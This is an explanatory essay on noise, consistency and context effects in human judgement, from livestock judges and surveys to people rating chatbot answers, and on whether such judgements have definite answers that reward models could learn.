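In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain why two judges differ by more than one judge differs from himself. They divide the variation in scores for the same case into three parts. Level noise arises because some judges are more generous than others on average. Stable pattern noise comes from a judge's lasting reactions to particular cases, such as a soft spot for heavily muscled horses. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's scores for the same case at different times. The squares of the three parts add up:

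system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

System noise is the total, measured as the standard deviation of the scores for the same case.

Suppose three judges each score three horses twice.

| | Mare | Grey gelding | Bay gelding | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 7 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 8, 8 | 6 |
| Carl | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 |
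| Horse's average | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The overall average is 6, so Anna is one point more generous than average and Carl is one point harsher. Each gave six scores, so squaring the one-point difference for all 12 scores and adding the results gives 12 for level noise.

The mare averages 6 and Anna is generous by one point, so we would expect Anna to give the mare 7. Anna's average for the mare is 8, which suggests that she particularly likes this horse. Carl is harsh, so we would expect him to give the bay 6, but he gives 5. If we square this difference for every judge and horse, and count the square once for each score, the total for stable pattern noise is also 12.

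Anna's two scores for the mare are each a point away from her average of 8. Ben's two scores for the mare and his two for the grey are also each a point away from his average for that horse. These six scores are each a point off, for a total of 6.

The three totals add up to 30, which is also the sum of the squared distances between each score and its horse's average. Dividing by the 18 scores gives 1.67, and the square root of that is the system noise, about 1.3 points. Anna scored each horse only twice, so some of her apparent liking for the mare could come from two generous days in a row. A real study would need more repeats or a correction for this.

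When each judge scores each horse only once, nobody can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Gmel and colleagues could still separate out level noise, because they calculated the intraclass correlation both with and without counting differences in generosity as disagreement. For the ground that the stallions covered at the walk, the correlation was 0.49 with those differences counted and 0.56 without. This implies that differences between the stallions produced 49 per cent of the variation and differences in generosity about an eighth. Nearly two fifths came from stable patterns and occasions together, so the seven judges may have held settled but different opinions of the stallions, or each might have scored them differently on another occasion.

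The figures for the pig judges, if they are right, allow a fuller breakdown of the variation in each judge's scores. Differences in generosity between judges do not affect correlations. If the judges spread their scores equally widely, the correlation between them gives the share of each judge's variation that he has in common with the others, which is 50 per cent. His correlation with himself includes both that share and his own stable pattern. The stable pattern would therefore make up 46 per cent, and occasion noise only 4 per cent. On these numbers, each judge had steady opinions about the pigs that differed a lot from the other judges' opinions.

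Kahneman and his co-authors treat all three parts as unwanted, which makes sense for a show where the ribbons shouldn't depend on which judge turns up. But a developer who wants a program to judge like Anna should remove only the occasion noise and keep her generosity and her liking for the mare, because they are part of how she judges.

### People who rate for AI developers

People who rate text and pictures for AI developers seldom judge the same item twice. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it has stored about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair used stored personal information. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68 per cent).

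When participants had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 pairs (74 per cent). When they had called it only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (59 per cent). The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model. With so few pairs, the gap between 74 and 59 per cent could easily be chance, though people are probably steadier about their strong preferences. Small differences between the answers probably don't explain the changes of mind, because the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially. The participants were also judging answers to their own questions, which they presumably understood.

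In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how well ten captions described their pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody rated the same caption twice. Their average ratings correlated at 0.931 with those in an existing dataset, but the correlation between pairs of raters averaged only 0.654.

The first figure says little about the individuals, because averaging raises a correlation. If any two people correlate at r, then the averages of two similar panels of k people should correlate at

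kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.654 and panels of eight, this comes to 0.94. Averaging largely cancels out the differences between individuals, as it did when Goldberg pooled the psychologists' ratings.

The averages also don't show how people disagreed. Two captions had the same average, 2.38, but one got eight ratings between 1 and 3, while the other got six ratings of 1 or 2 and two of 5. A program trained only on the averages would treat the two captions as equally good.

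When Minni and colleagues asked the same people to compare two captioned pictures instead, any two of them agreed 95 per cent of the time on average, far more often than the chatbot users agreed with themselves. The captioned pictures differed by an average of 2.57 points in the dataset, on a five-point scale, so most of the choices were easy, and the higher agreement does not make these people steadier judges. When they chose between two captions for the same picture, with an average difference of 1.16 points, agreement fell to 90 per cent.

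Ratings can also look close because the scale is short. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Two raters were within a point of each other 84.1 per cent of the time for similarity of form, 81.5 per cent for meaning and 78.1 per cent for overall similarity. But two people picking numbers at random would be within a point 52 per cent of the time. Raters agreed least on overall similarity, though the differences are small.

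In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of people's ratings for AI training by comparing the ratings each person gave to similar prompts. When they removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

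Comparing a person's ratings of two similar prompts is weaker evidence about individuals than having them rate the same prompt twice, since a person can have good reason to rate similar prompts differently. The change in the average when inconsistent people are left out also doesn't show that they held different opinions from the rest. People who pick numbers at random from 0 to 100 will average about 50, so leaving them out moves the overall average away from the middle. But the size of the change shows that a developer can't assume inconsistent ratings will cancel out.

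### A judge can be consistent without having a definite answer

The most obvious reason for caution when a judge repeats a score is that he may remember it. To reduce this risk, researchers can hide his earlier scores, wait, and mix up the order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* describes a design in which raters saw some pairs of texts again after a long delay, with the two texts in reverse order. But Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how long to wait. The judge may still remember his score after an hour, but after a year his standards may have changed, in which case a different score would not show that he lacked a definite answer the first time.

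Carl, in the table, repeats all of his scores because he gives every horse a 5. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) describes an index by David Weiss and James Shanteau that guards against rewarding this kind of consistency. It divides how much a judge's scores differ between items by how much they vary for similar ones. For Carl, that would be zero divided by zero. *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2012) likewise uses separate measures for a wine judge's bias, his variation and his ability to tell wines apart.

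A judge who does tell horses apart may still be repeating an arbitrary choice. Suppose he would be equally happy to give the mare a 5 or an 8, but always writes down the lower number when he can't decide. He will give her a 5 every time, and his scores for other horses may be sensible. Showing him the mare again will never reveal that he would have accepted an 8. To find that out, the researcher would have to ask for his response set, meaning all the scores he considers reasonable.

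*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that employers check people who compare answers for AI training by giving them the same pair twice. The employer could then base pay on how often the two choices match. The proposal assumes that a committed worker will usually repeat her choice. But a worker who knows about the check could also pass it by always choosing the longer answer, so rewarding consistency could encourage this habit.

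Pressure to agree with other judges can have a similar effect. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* (Linacre, 1998) describes a common system in which two judges rate every performance, and a third steps in if they differ by more than one point. Judges who disagree too often may lose their place on the panel, so they learn to avoid very high and very low ratings when in doubt. The ratings then look more reliable, but Linacre points out that they contain less information about the performances.

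A person can also rate consistently while judging the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". He may have a genuine and stable view of how informative each answer is, so his ratings will repeat well, but they won't show how helpful he finds the answers in any wider sense.

A judge's scores for a set of horses can correlate highly between two rounds even if his score for one horse changes a lot. Suppose his scores for 20 horses have a standard deviation of 2 points. In the second round, he repeats 19 of the scores exactly but raises one mare from 5 to 8. The two sets of scores will still correlate at about 0.95, the figure that Bowen and colleagues found for their assessors. Reliability describes a set of judgements as a whole, so it cannot establish that the judge has a definite answer for every item in the set.

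### A judge can be inconsistent and still have one

People also give inconsistent answers to questions that have a definite answer. Vitlo had judges estimate physical features of live pigs, such as length and back fat thickness, which anyone can measure after slaughter. The repeatability of their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.96 and averaged 0.62. The thickness of a pig's fat didn't change between estimates, so the differences between a judge's estimates were errors. A judge might similarly misreport his own evaluation, but we don't know that he has a settled evaluation to misreport, as we know that a pig's fat has a thickness.

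Carelessness can also look like a change of mind. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in AI-generated, spoken-style descriptions of video clips, then later marked 90 of them again. For the Italian descriptions, the annotators' agreement with their own earlier marks (kappa) was 0.66 for wording that sounded too English, but only 0.19 for failing to name a character. Whether a description includes a name seems much less a matter of taste than whether it sounds too English, so the annotators may well have overlooked a missing name in one of the rounds without any doubt about what counts as an error. The 0.19 is a rough estimate, however, because the Italian sample had only 26 such tags.

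Other judges' scores can help show whether an inconsistent judge is aiming at something definite. *Evaluation of classifiers that score linear type traits and body condition score* uses cows with the same fathers to compare classifiers, the people who score a breed's cattle. Inherited differences explained relatively little of the variation in one classifier's scores, which suggests that his scores were noisy. But the inherited differences that his scores reflected were closely related to those in his colleagues' scores. He seems to have looked for the same qualities as they did but made more mistakes.

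In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. Their second scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than either annotator's second scores did with their own first scores. The annotators may have come to understand the scale in the same way, in which case their first scores partly reflected misunderstandings of it.

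But the choice of texts could also explain this. The two annotators had originally been far apart on many of them, in some cases by more than 50 points. Choosing such texts will pick up cases where an annotator's first score was unusually far off, so the second scores would tend to be closer together even if neither annotator had learned anything.

Even without these problems, two rounds are too few to tell a weak preference from no preference. Either could produce the 68 per cent of chatbot users' choices that matched after three days. A user who has a favourite in every pair and picks it 80 per cent of the time will pick the favourite twice or the other answer twice in 68 per cent of pairs (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A user who has a completely settled preference in 36 per cent of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest will also match herself 68 per cent of the time, in all of the first group and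 half of the second.

A third round would not distinguish the two users, because both would give the same answer all three times in 52 per cent of pairs. After ten rounds, however, the first user would have given ten identical answers in about 11 per cent of pairs, and the second in about 36 per cent. This assumes that neither user remembers her earlier choices, which becomes harder to believe with every round.

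It also assumes that nothing relevant changes between rounds. Occasion noise includes every difference between a judge's scores for the same horse, even if the difference depends predictably on which other horses the judge has just seen.

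## Does the score depend on what else the judge sees and how the question is put?

A context effect is a change in a rating caused by something other than the item being rated, such as the other horses in the class or the wording of the question. These effects are common, and some are regular enough to predict. If the judge scores the mare 5 on some days and 8 on others because of the horses he sees her with, we may be able to infer a single opinion of her from both scores.

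### One mare in two classes

In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory, which treats a rating as a compromise between two ways of using a scale. A judge can spread the scale evenly between the worst horse and the best, so that a horse halfway between them in quality gets a middling score. Or he can use every score about equally often, so that the middling score goes to the horse with as many rivals above her as below. The theory takes a weighted average of the two:

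rating = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (rank position)

Both positions run from 0 for the worst horse to 1 for the best. In experiments, the weight w is usually about 0.5. It rises when the presentation draws attention to the best and worst items, and falls when it draws attention to how the items bunch together.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the mare's quality is 60 on the judge's private scale. He sees her once in a weak class and once in a strong one. Her position in the range is her distance above the worst horse, divided by the distance from the worst to the best. Her rank position is the share of her rivals that she beats.

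| | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the other horses | 26, 40, 50, 66 | 30, 65, 68, 70 |
| Mare's position in the range | 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| Mare's rank position | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score out of 10 | 8 | 5 |

This judge never changes his mind about the mare. If he met the strong class on six days and the weak class on four, he would give her 5 six times and 8 four times. Anyone who knew w and the values of the other horses could work out his private value for her from either score. In the weak class, a score of 8 and a rank position of 0.75 imply a range position of 0.85, which is 60 on the private scale. The 5 in the strong class also gives 60. So a score can shift even when the evaluation behind it is definite.

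A developer who ignores the classes will rank some horses in the wrong order. By the same formula, the horse worth 65 scores only 6.9 in the strong class, while the mare, worth 60, scores 8 in the weak one. A program trained on both scores, with no information about the classes, will tend to rate the mare higher, although the judge thinks she is the worse horse.

The theory assumes, but does not demonstrate, that the judge has a fixed value of 60 for the mare. For simple objects, a researcher can check the equivalent assumption. *JUDGEMAP* (Petkov, 2005), a doctoral thesis on how people make ratings, describes an experiment in which Parducci and a colleague had people judge squares of nine sizes. The same square got higher ratings when most of the others were small than when most were large. The square's size stayed the same, so the change came from how people rated it. Other researchers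 found similar shifts with photographs of women's faces and with offers of flats to rent, but nobody can physically measure a face's attractiveness the way they can measure a square's size.

The best test would be to have the judge score the mare and many other horses in different classes, then look for one set of private values that fits all his scores. If one set fits, he probably has a settled opinion of each horse. If none does, either he has no fixed values or he doesn't use the scale as the theory describes.

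### Is every judgement a comparison?

Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, goes further than Parducci, claiming that there are no absolute judgements, only comparisons of one thing with another. On this view, the mare's 60 expresses how she compares with something else, usually the last horse the judge saw, rather than a score he already had in his mind.

Laming's evidence comes mostly from experiments with simple sensations. In one by Irwin Pollack, people heard a single tone and had to identify it from a known set. They made no mistakes until the set reached five tones, and however many more Pollack added, they never did better than if they could identify five perfectly. Yet people comparing tones in pairs can tell apart about 2,000 steps of pitch over the same range, so they are far better at comparing tones than at identifying one on its own.

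In another experiment, people used numbers to rate the loudness of each tone in a long series. They often repeated their number when the same tone came twice in a row, but their numbers varied much more when the next tone was different. We would expect this if each person was using the last tone as a reference point, because two things are easiest to compare when they are the same.

Laming acknowledges that results with tones may not apply to marking exam scripts. His 1984 claim was narrower, covering only "continuous sensory attributes" and allowing a few exceptions. Colour and the angle of a line are exceptions to the limit of five, apparently because they contain natural reference points. An experienced judge's picture of the ideal horse might also serve as a reference point. Horses also differ in many ways at once, and people can identify more than five tones when loudness varies as well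 as pitch, though not as many as 25.

The high repeat correlations of some livestock judges are consistent with Laming's limit of five, because a judge who could sort pigs into only five grades, but did so without error, would repeat his scores perfectly.

*Everything is relative* (2003), the published version of a 2002 lecture on social judgement, makes the broader and more plausible claim that any judgement compares its target with a relevant norm or standard. But a standard can stay the same for years. If the judge compares the mare with the ideal of her breed, her score can stay the same too, but if he compares her with the last horse, her score will change depending on which horse that was. So the claim does not settle whether she has a definite score.

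Even if Laming is right about horses, the judge might have a definite answer to every comparison. He could always put the mare above the grey gelding and below the bay, yet be unable to score any of them out of ten. A developer would then do better to collect comparisons rather than scores. *Is It All Relative?*, a review of research on ratings of people, such as employees' job performance, reports that comparative ratings tend to be more valid than absolute ones. This could be because people have no absolute scale, or because an explicit comparison gives every rater the same reference group instead of leaving each to imagine their own.

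### Similar contexts with opposite effects

Range–frequency theory mostly predicts contrast, where an item scores lower when the items around it are better. Petkov also collects many cases of assimilation, where an item's rating moves towards those of the items around it. When people rated two faces at the same time, the two ratings were closer together than when they rated each face alone. But after watching a television programme featuring a strikingly attractive woman, people gave lower ratings to photographs of other women.

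Small changes in procedure can reverse the direction of a context effect. In one experiment, people rated the heaviness of weights on a scale from 1 to 6 while holding a reference weight they were told to think of as a 6. The other weights seemed heavier than usual when the reference was the heaviest in the set, and lighter than usual when it was heavier than anything in the set. In another experiment, people who listed three good things that had recently happened to them said they were more satisfied with their lives than people who listed three bad ones. When the events came from the past ten years, the result reversed.

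Both effects can occur in the same rating. People who judged the lengths of a series of lines moved their ratings towards the last number they had given (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) but away from the length of the last line (−0.25). A judge who has just given a good horse a 9 may therefore feel pulled towards another high number while finding the mare disappointing.

Petkov thinks that several mechanisms compete, and that the rating shows only which one won. He knows of no single scheme that predicts which way the rating will shift. In his computer model of judgement, the comparison group includes items in view, items seen recently and similar items recalled from memory. A judge who looks at a mare alone in a field may therefore still be comparing her with other horses, and nobody else can tell which ones.

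People may even compare an outcome with one that never happens. Parducci and a colleague ran a make-believe gambling game in which players could win up to $200 but never lose more than $100. Players rated the largest loss as only moderately dissatisfying, as if they imagined they could have lost $200.

### Changing the order of two questions

Changing only the order of two questions can change people's answers. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 survey in which 37 per cent of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. The figure was 73 per cent among people who had first answered whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters.

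Answers about the American reporters also changed with the order of the questions. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Stuart Armstrong reports that 90 per cent of people would admit them when asked that question first, but only 66 per cent when asked it second. He concludes that most of these people's values were underdetermined.

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness, which says that both sides should get the same treatment. According to Stark and colleagues, the norm can change a person's answer only if she accepts it, likes one side better than the other, and doesn't think of the norm until the second question. She could therefore have firm views about both communism and fairness. If she would always put fairness first once she thought of it, then "yes" is a good candidate for her real answer, and her "no" was an oversight. If she has no settled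 view about which matters more, neither answer is a good candidate.

Data from a later repeat of the experiment support the idea that people were trying to be consistent. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* separates people by whether they would admit communist reporters. Nearly everyone who would admit communist reporters would also admit American ones, whichever question came first. Among people who would refuse communist reporters, only 21.6 per cent would admit American ones when the question about communists came first, compared with 40.0 per cent when the question about Americans came first. These groups had only 74 and 40 people, and question order also affected who was in them, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

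Other order effects may come from a change in what people think the question means. In a 1979 survey, 60.7 per cent of Americans said that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. When the question followed one about a serious birth defect, only 48.1 per cent agreed. Perhaps people took the later question to exclude birth defects, and so answered a different question. Or wanting no more children may have seemed a weaker reason after they had considered a stronger one.

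Both explanations have evidence against them. Smith points out that support fell by about 13 points even among people who opposed abortion for birth defects, who should have had nothing to exclude. When Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 countries between 2013 and 2015, the effect appeared in most of them, including some where people did not consider a birth defect a much stronger reason. So researchers can reproduce the effect reliably, but they don't know what causes it.

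An average can also hide people who move in opposite directions. In another survey that Smith analyses, some people answered questions about alienation, meaning feeling powerless and left out, before saying how much confidence they had in major companies, and others answered them afterwards. When the alienation questions came first, the share with a great deal of confidence was lower among people with middling levels of alienation (10 per cent, against 33 per cent when they came later) but higher among the least alienated (52 per cent, against 40 per cent). The least alienated group had only 108 people, so the reversal could be chance. If it is real, a program would need information about who is answering as well as which questions came before.

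### Judging singly, side by side, or by price

Christopher Hsee, who studies judgement and decision-making, asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the like-new one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the like-new one and $27 for the torn one.

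Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Seeing a second dictionary gives people something to compare the number of entries with. Similarly, a horse judge might notice a crooked leg in a horse seen alone, but need a second horse to appreciate how long the first one's stride is.

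Different people priced the single dictionaries, so the averages do not show that any one person changed his mind. The reversal could occur even if people's values were fixed. The mare outscores a better horse when they are in separate classes, and people who see one dictionary may similarly compare it with others they imagine. In that case, the side-by-side prices would show the real order. But if Hsee is right, the number of entries itself counts for more when people see both dictionaries, so the prices do not reflect a fixed overall value.

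Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the same person could rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose one bet from each pair, and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of the 173 people (73 per cent) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

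If each bet had one value for a person, and both her choices and her prices followed it, they would rank the bets in the same order. Random error could cause some mismatches, but it should not push nearly all of them in one direction, and reversals the other way were much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money, expecting the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted.

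Range–frequency theory cannot explain this result with a fixed value for each bet, because within one class its formula can raise or lower a horse's score but never rank a worse horse above a better one. The reversals are therefore stronger evidence against a single underlying value than shifts in scores are.

### Ratings of language models

AI developers see a similar mismatch between scores and choices. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover had people score chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and also choose between pairs of them. The order implied by the scores disagreed with the choices about 60 per cent of the time. Some of this may only be because the scale is coarse, since a person can prefer one of two answers that both deserve a 5. But people also seemed to value different things in the two tasks. They gave higher scores to answers that were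 denser with information, and emphasised accuracy more when they compared two.

The mismatch also affected which models looked better. Models trained on choices did better than models trained on scores when the evaluators made choices, but not when the evaluators gave scores. The format a developer uses to collect judgements may therefore determine which qualities the program learns to produce.

What people expect of a model can affect their ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and across three generations of Claude. Each person first read a page describing a model's abilities. A third read about the model they would actually use, a third about a more capable model from the same family, and a third about a less capable one. They then used their assigned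 model to create an image, write a message to an employer and make up funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

Before using the models, people who had read an exaggerated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while people who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79. A smaller gap remained after the three tasks. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of what people produced, which depended on the model they actually used.

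Morabito and colleagues also used two questionnaires to look at what predicted a change in people's opinions of a model. Whether people felt the model had met their expectations was a fairly strong predictor (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), but the quality of their work was not (−0.01 and 0.11).

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated with human graders' at only about 0.30, roughly the same as the human graders' correlation with one another. Noisy grades make any relation look weaker, although these were good enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Also, when people say that a model met their expectations, they are close to saying that their opinion of it has held up or improved. The gap produced by the descriptions is better evidence, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random.

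They extend their warning to the data behind public leaderboards, where users vote on which model is better. Their own participants each read a model's name and rated one model. Expectations should matter less on leaderboards that hide the names, unless users can recognise a model from its style.

### Can the context be an input?

If f(horse) has no single value, a developer could still hope to copy the judge by computing f(horse, context). This function would return 8 for the mare in the weak class and 5 in the strong one. For the survey, the context would be the order of the questions, and for the bets, whether the person is choosing or setting a price. These contexts are few and easy to record.

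When the score depends on context, the judgement still has a definite answer for each context as long as the same context always gets the same score. Suppose the judge's four 8s for the mare all came on the four days when he saw her in the weak class, and his six 5s on the other days. If the class made no difference, the chance of all four 8s falling on those four days would be 1 in 210. If he gave her both 5s and 8s in the weak class, the class would not fully explain the scores.

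A good theory makes the program's task much easier. With twenty other horses, the mare could face 4,845 different sets of four rivals, and no judge will score her in all of them. But with the range–frequency formula, the program needs only the values of the best and worst horses and the number of rivals she beats to predict her score in a class the judge has never seen.

For most contexts, there is no such formula. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) describes many ways in which an earlier question can affect a later one. The earlier question can change the apparent meaning of the later one, bring a principle to mind, supply new information or simply tire people. These effects can combine or cancel, and some persist even when other questions come in between. Recording only the previous question, or the current class of horses, would therefore miss part of the context. Petkov cites a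 finding that when the mix of items changes, people's ratings take several items to adjust.

A list of contexts is informative only if it is short enough for some of them to come up again. The developer could instead count everything about the moment as context, including the time, the weather and the judge's last thought. No two moments would then be the same, so the score could never contradict the function. The mare could be a 5 on Tuesday at noon and an 8 on Wednesday at noon. But such a function would fit just as well if the judge rolled dice or constructed each score on the spot, so the fit doesn't show whether he has a definite answer.

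Even if a score depends entirely on a few influences, a program cannot take them into account if nobody recorded them. Ordinary training data does not include the horses the judge remembers, the loss a gambler imagines or what a colleague said about a chatbot. Morabito and colleagues suggest asking people about their expectations when they give a rating, so that researchers can allow for them. That would work for influences that people notice and can report.

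Developers can also randomise what they can't record. If they show horses in a random order, no horse benefits every time from following a poor one. But the average still depends on the mix of contexts, so it isn't what the judge thinks of a horse apart from any context. The mare averages 6.5 if half of her classes are weak and 7.7 if nine in ten are.

Suppose, finally, that the developer has a complete record and a program that predicts every score. A buyer who asks what the judge thinks of the mare still has to say in which context. If the question were factual, we would have a principled way to choose. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, observe that factual questions have individual true values, unlike questions of opinion. If the judge were guessing the mare's weight, we could weigh her and trust the context in which his guesses came closest. We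 can't choose a context this way for her overall quality, because it has no true value to compare his scores with.

Sometimes the purpose of the judgement supplies a context. A show needs each horse ranked against the others in the ring that day. A buyer choosing between two mares will want to see them side by side, but once he takes one home he may never see the other again, so how she strikes him on her own could matter more. If the judge really has a private value of 60 for the mare, the program doesn't need a context, because it could report that value and ignore the classes. If his comparisons are stable but his scores are not, it could report the order instead. Cases like the bets are harder because the order itself changes with the question.

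The developer could ask the judge which of his scores he stands by. Armstrong considers a similar question, whether our behaviour when drunk reveals our true values, and replies by asking whether we want it to. He adds that if we decided to respect our drunken values, we would probably make that decision sober. The judge, too, has to answer in some context. If he stands by the 5 both after seeing the weak class and after seeing the strong one, the developer has a good reason to treat it as his answer. If he stands by the 8 after the weak class and the 5 after the strong one, his reply is just another judgement that depends on context.

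## Is the score stored in the judge's mind or made when asked?

Range–frequency theory explains the mare's 8 in a weak class and 5 in a strong one by assuming that the judge has a private value for her before he gives either score. Many psychologists doubt that people already have such values. Amos Tversky, a psychologist, and Richard Thaler, an economist, illustrated the disagreement with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". If the third umpire is right about horses too, the judge's evaluation of the mare is a constructed judgement, meaning that he forms it when somebody asks for it.

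A judgement made when asked can still have a definite answer. Few people have memorised the product of 17 and 24, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 408. If the judge always weighed the same features in the same way, he could work out his score afresh each time and always get 5. His judgement would lack a definite answer only if he could just as properly have reached a different score.

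### A fixed value that wobbles

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model in which each item has a fixed position on a person's private scale. Whenever she looks at the item, it makes an impression on her somewhere near that position, and her impressions over many occasions follow a bell curve. Faced with two items, she picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently and equally widely,

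P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

Here μ is an item's fixed position, σ is the standard deviation of the impressions, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the mare's position is 6.2, the grey gelding's is 5, and σ is 1. The judge will then prefer the mare about 80 per cent of the time and the gelding the other 20 per cent, although his underlying opinion of them never changes. The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models replaces Φ with a slightly different curve.

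Evidence could count against Thurstone's model. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't fit a judge who regularly prefers one horse to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A judge who gives the mare 5s and 8s but never a 6 or a 7 is also hard to explain with the model. He might use the scale unevenly, so that hardly any impression earns a 6 or a 7, but then he should rarely give those scores to other horses either, which we could check.

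Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that he stores a position for the mare. Suppose he stores nothing, and each time he is asked, he notices about thirty small details about her, more or less at random, and averages his reactions. Averages of many independent reactions also follow something close to a bell curve. His scores would therefore look like reports of a stored value with some error added, but μ would only be the middle of the scores he tends to construct.

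### Mr Brown's true score

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested applying the astronomers' theory of errors to examinations, mainly to the marking of essays. He thought it reasonable to treat the average judgement of competent critics as the true judgement, and departures from it as errors. Astronomers who measure a planet's position several times get slightly different figures. They average these because they have reason to believe that small disturbances push the figures equally often in either direction.

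Psychologists can't measure a person repeatedly in this way, because he remembers his answers, learns and gets tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who wrote the standard account of test theory in 1968, avoided the problem with an imaginary experiment. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) traces it to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Somebody asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, many times over. Mr Brown isn't certain how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. The proportion of times he says yes is his true score. More generally, a person's true score is his average score over these imagined repetitions, and his error on any occasion is the difference between his actual score and that average.

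If the judge's ten scores for the mare, six 5s and four 8s, are typical, his true score for her is their average, 6.2. Each 5 is then an error of −1.2 and each 8 is an error of +1.8. These errors add up to zero, but so would the errors for any ten scores, because differences from an average always do.

Denny Borsboom builds an objection on this in *Measuring the Mind* (2005). When astronomers assume that their errors average out around the position a planet already has, they are making a claim about the world, and a badly aligned telescope would make it false. Lord and Novick made errors average out by definition, so a true score exists for any set of responses, even if no real attribute produced them. Borsboom invents a test that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, asks whether they are over six feet tall, and has them work out a sum. The tester adds up the results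 and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and it would probably be highly reliable, but nobody would think that it measures anything.

The true score can also differ from a definite fact. Suppose we write 1 for a patient who has Alzheimer's disease and 0 for one who doesn't. If a diagnostic test detects 80 per cent of cases, a patient who has the disease has a true score of 0.8 on it, although the correct value is 1. Similarly, the judge could always have thought the mare was a 5 and still have a true score of 6.2 for her, if he mistook her for a better horse on four days out of ten.

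Borsboom also asks what could vary between the repetitions. If the brainwashing returns Mr Brown to exactly the same state, it is unclear why he would ever change his answer. If we let something differ, such as his mood, his average depends on which differences we allow and how often each occurs. The mare's average also depends on the mix of weak and strong classes, and Lord and Novick's definition doesn't specify which mix to use.

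A developer can actually run this experiment on a language model by giving it the same photographs a thousand times, with no memory of earlier runs, and averaging its scores. We know why the scores vary, because the computer draws each one at random from the model's probabilities. The model therefore has a true score for the mare, and would have one even if those probabilities had no sensible basis.

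### Values built from reasons

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people rank bets one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing them. In a later article, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people work out their preferences when asked rather than consult a master list of values, and that the method they use can vary with the task.

Sometimes people plainly have no stored preference to consult. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by differences they thought they had noticed. But people who invent a preference between identical stockings may still have real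 preferences between stockings that differ.

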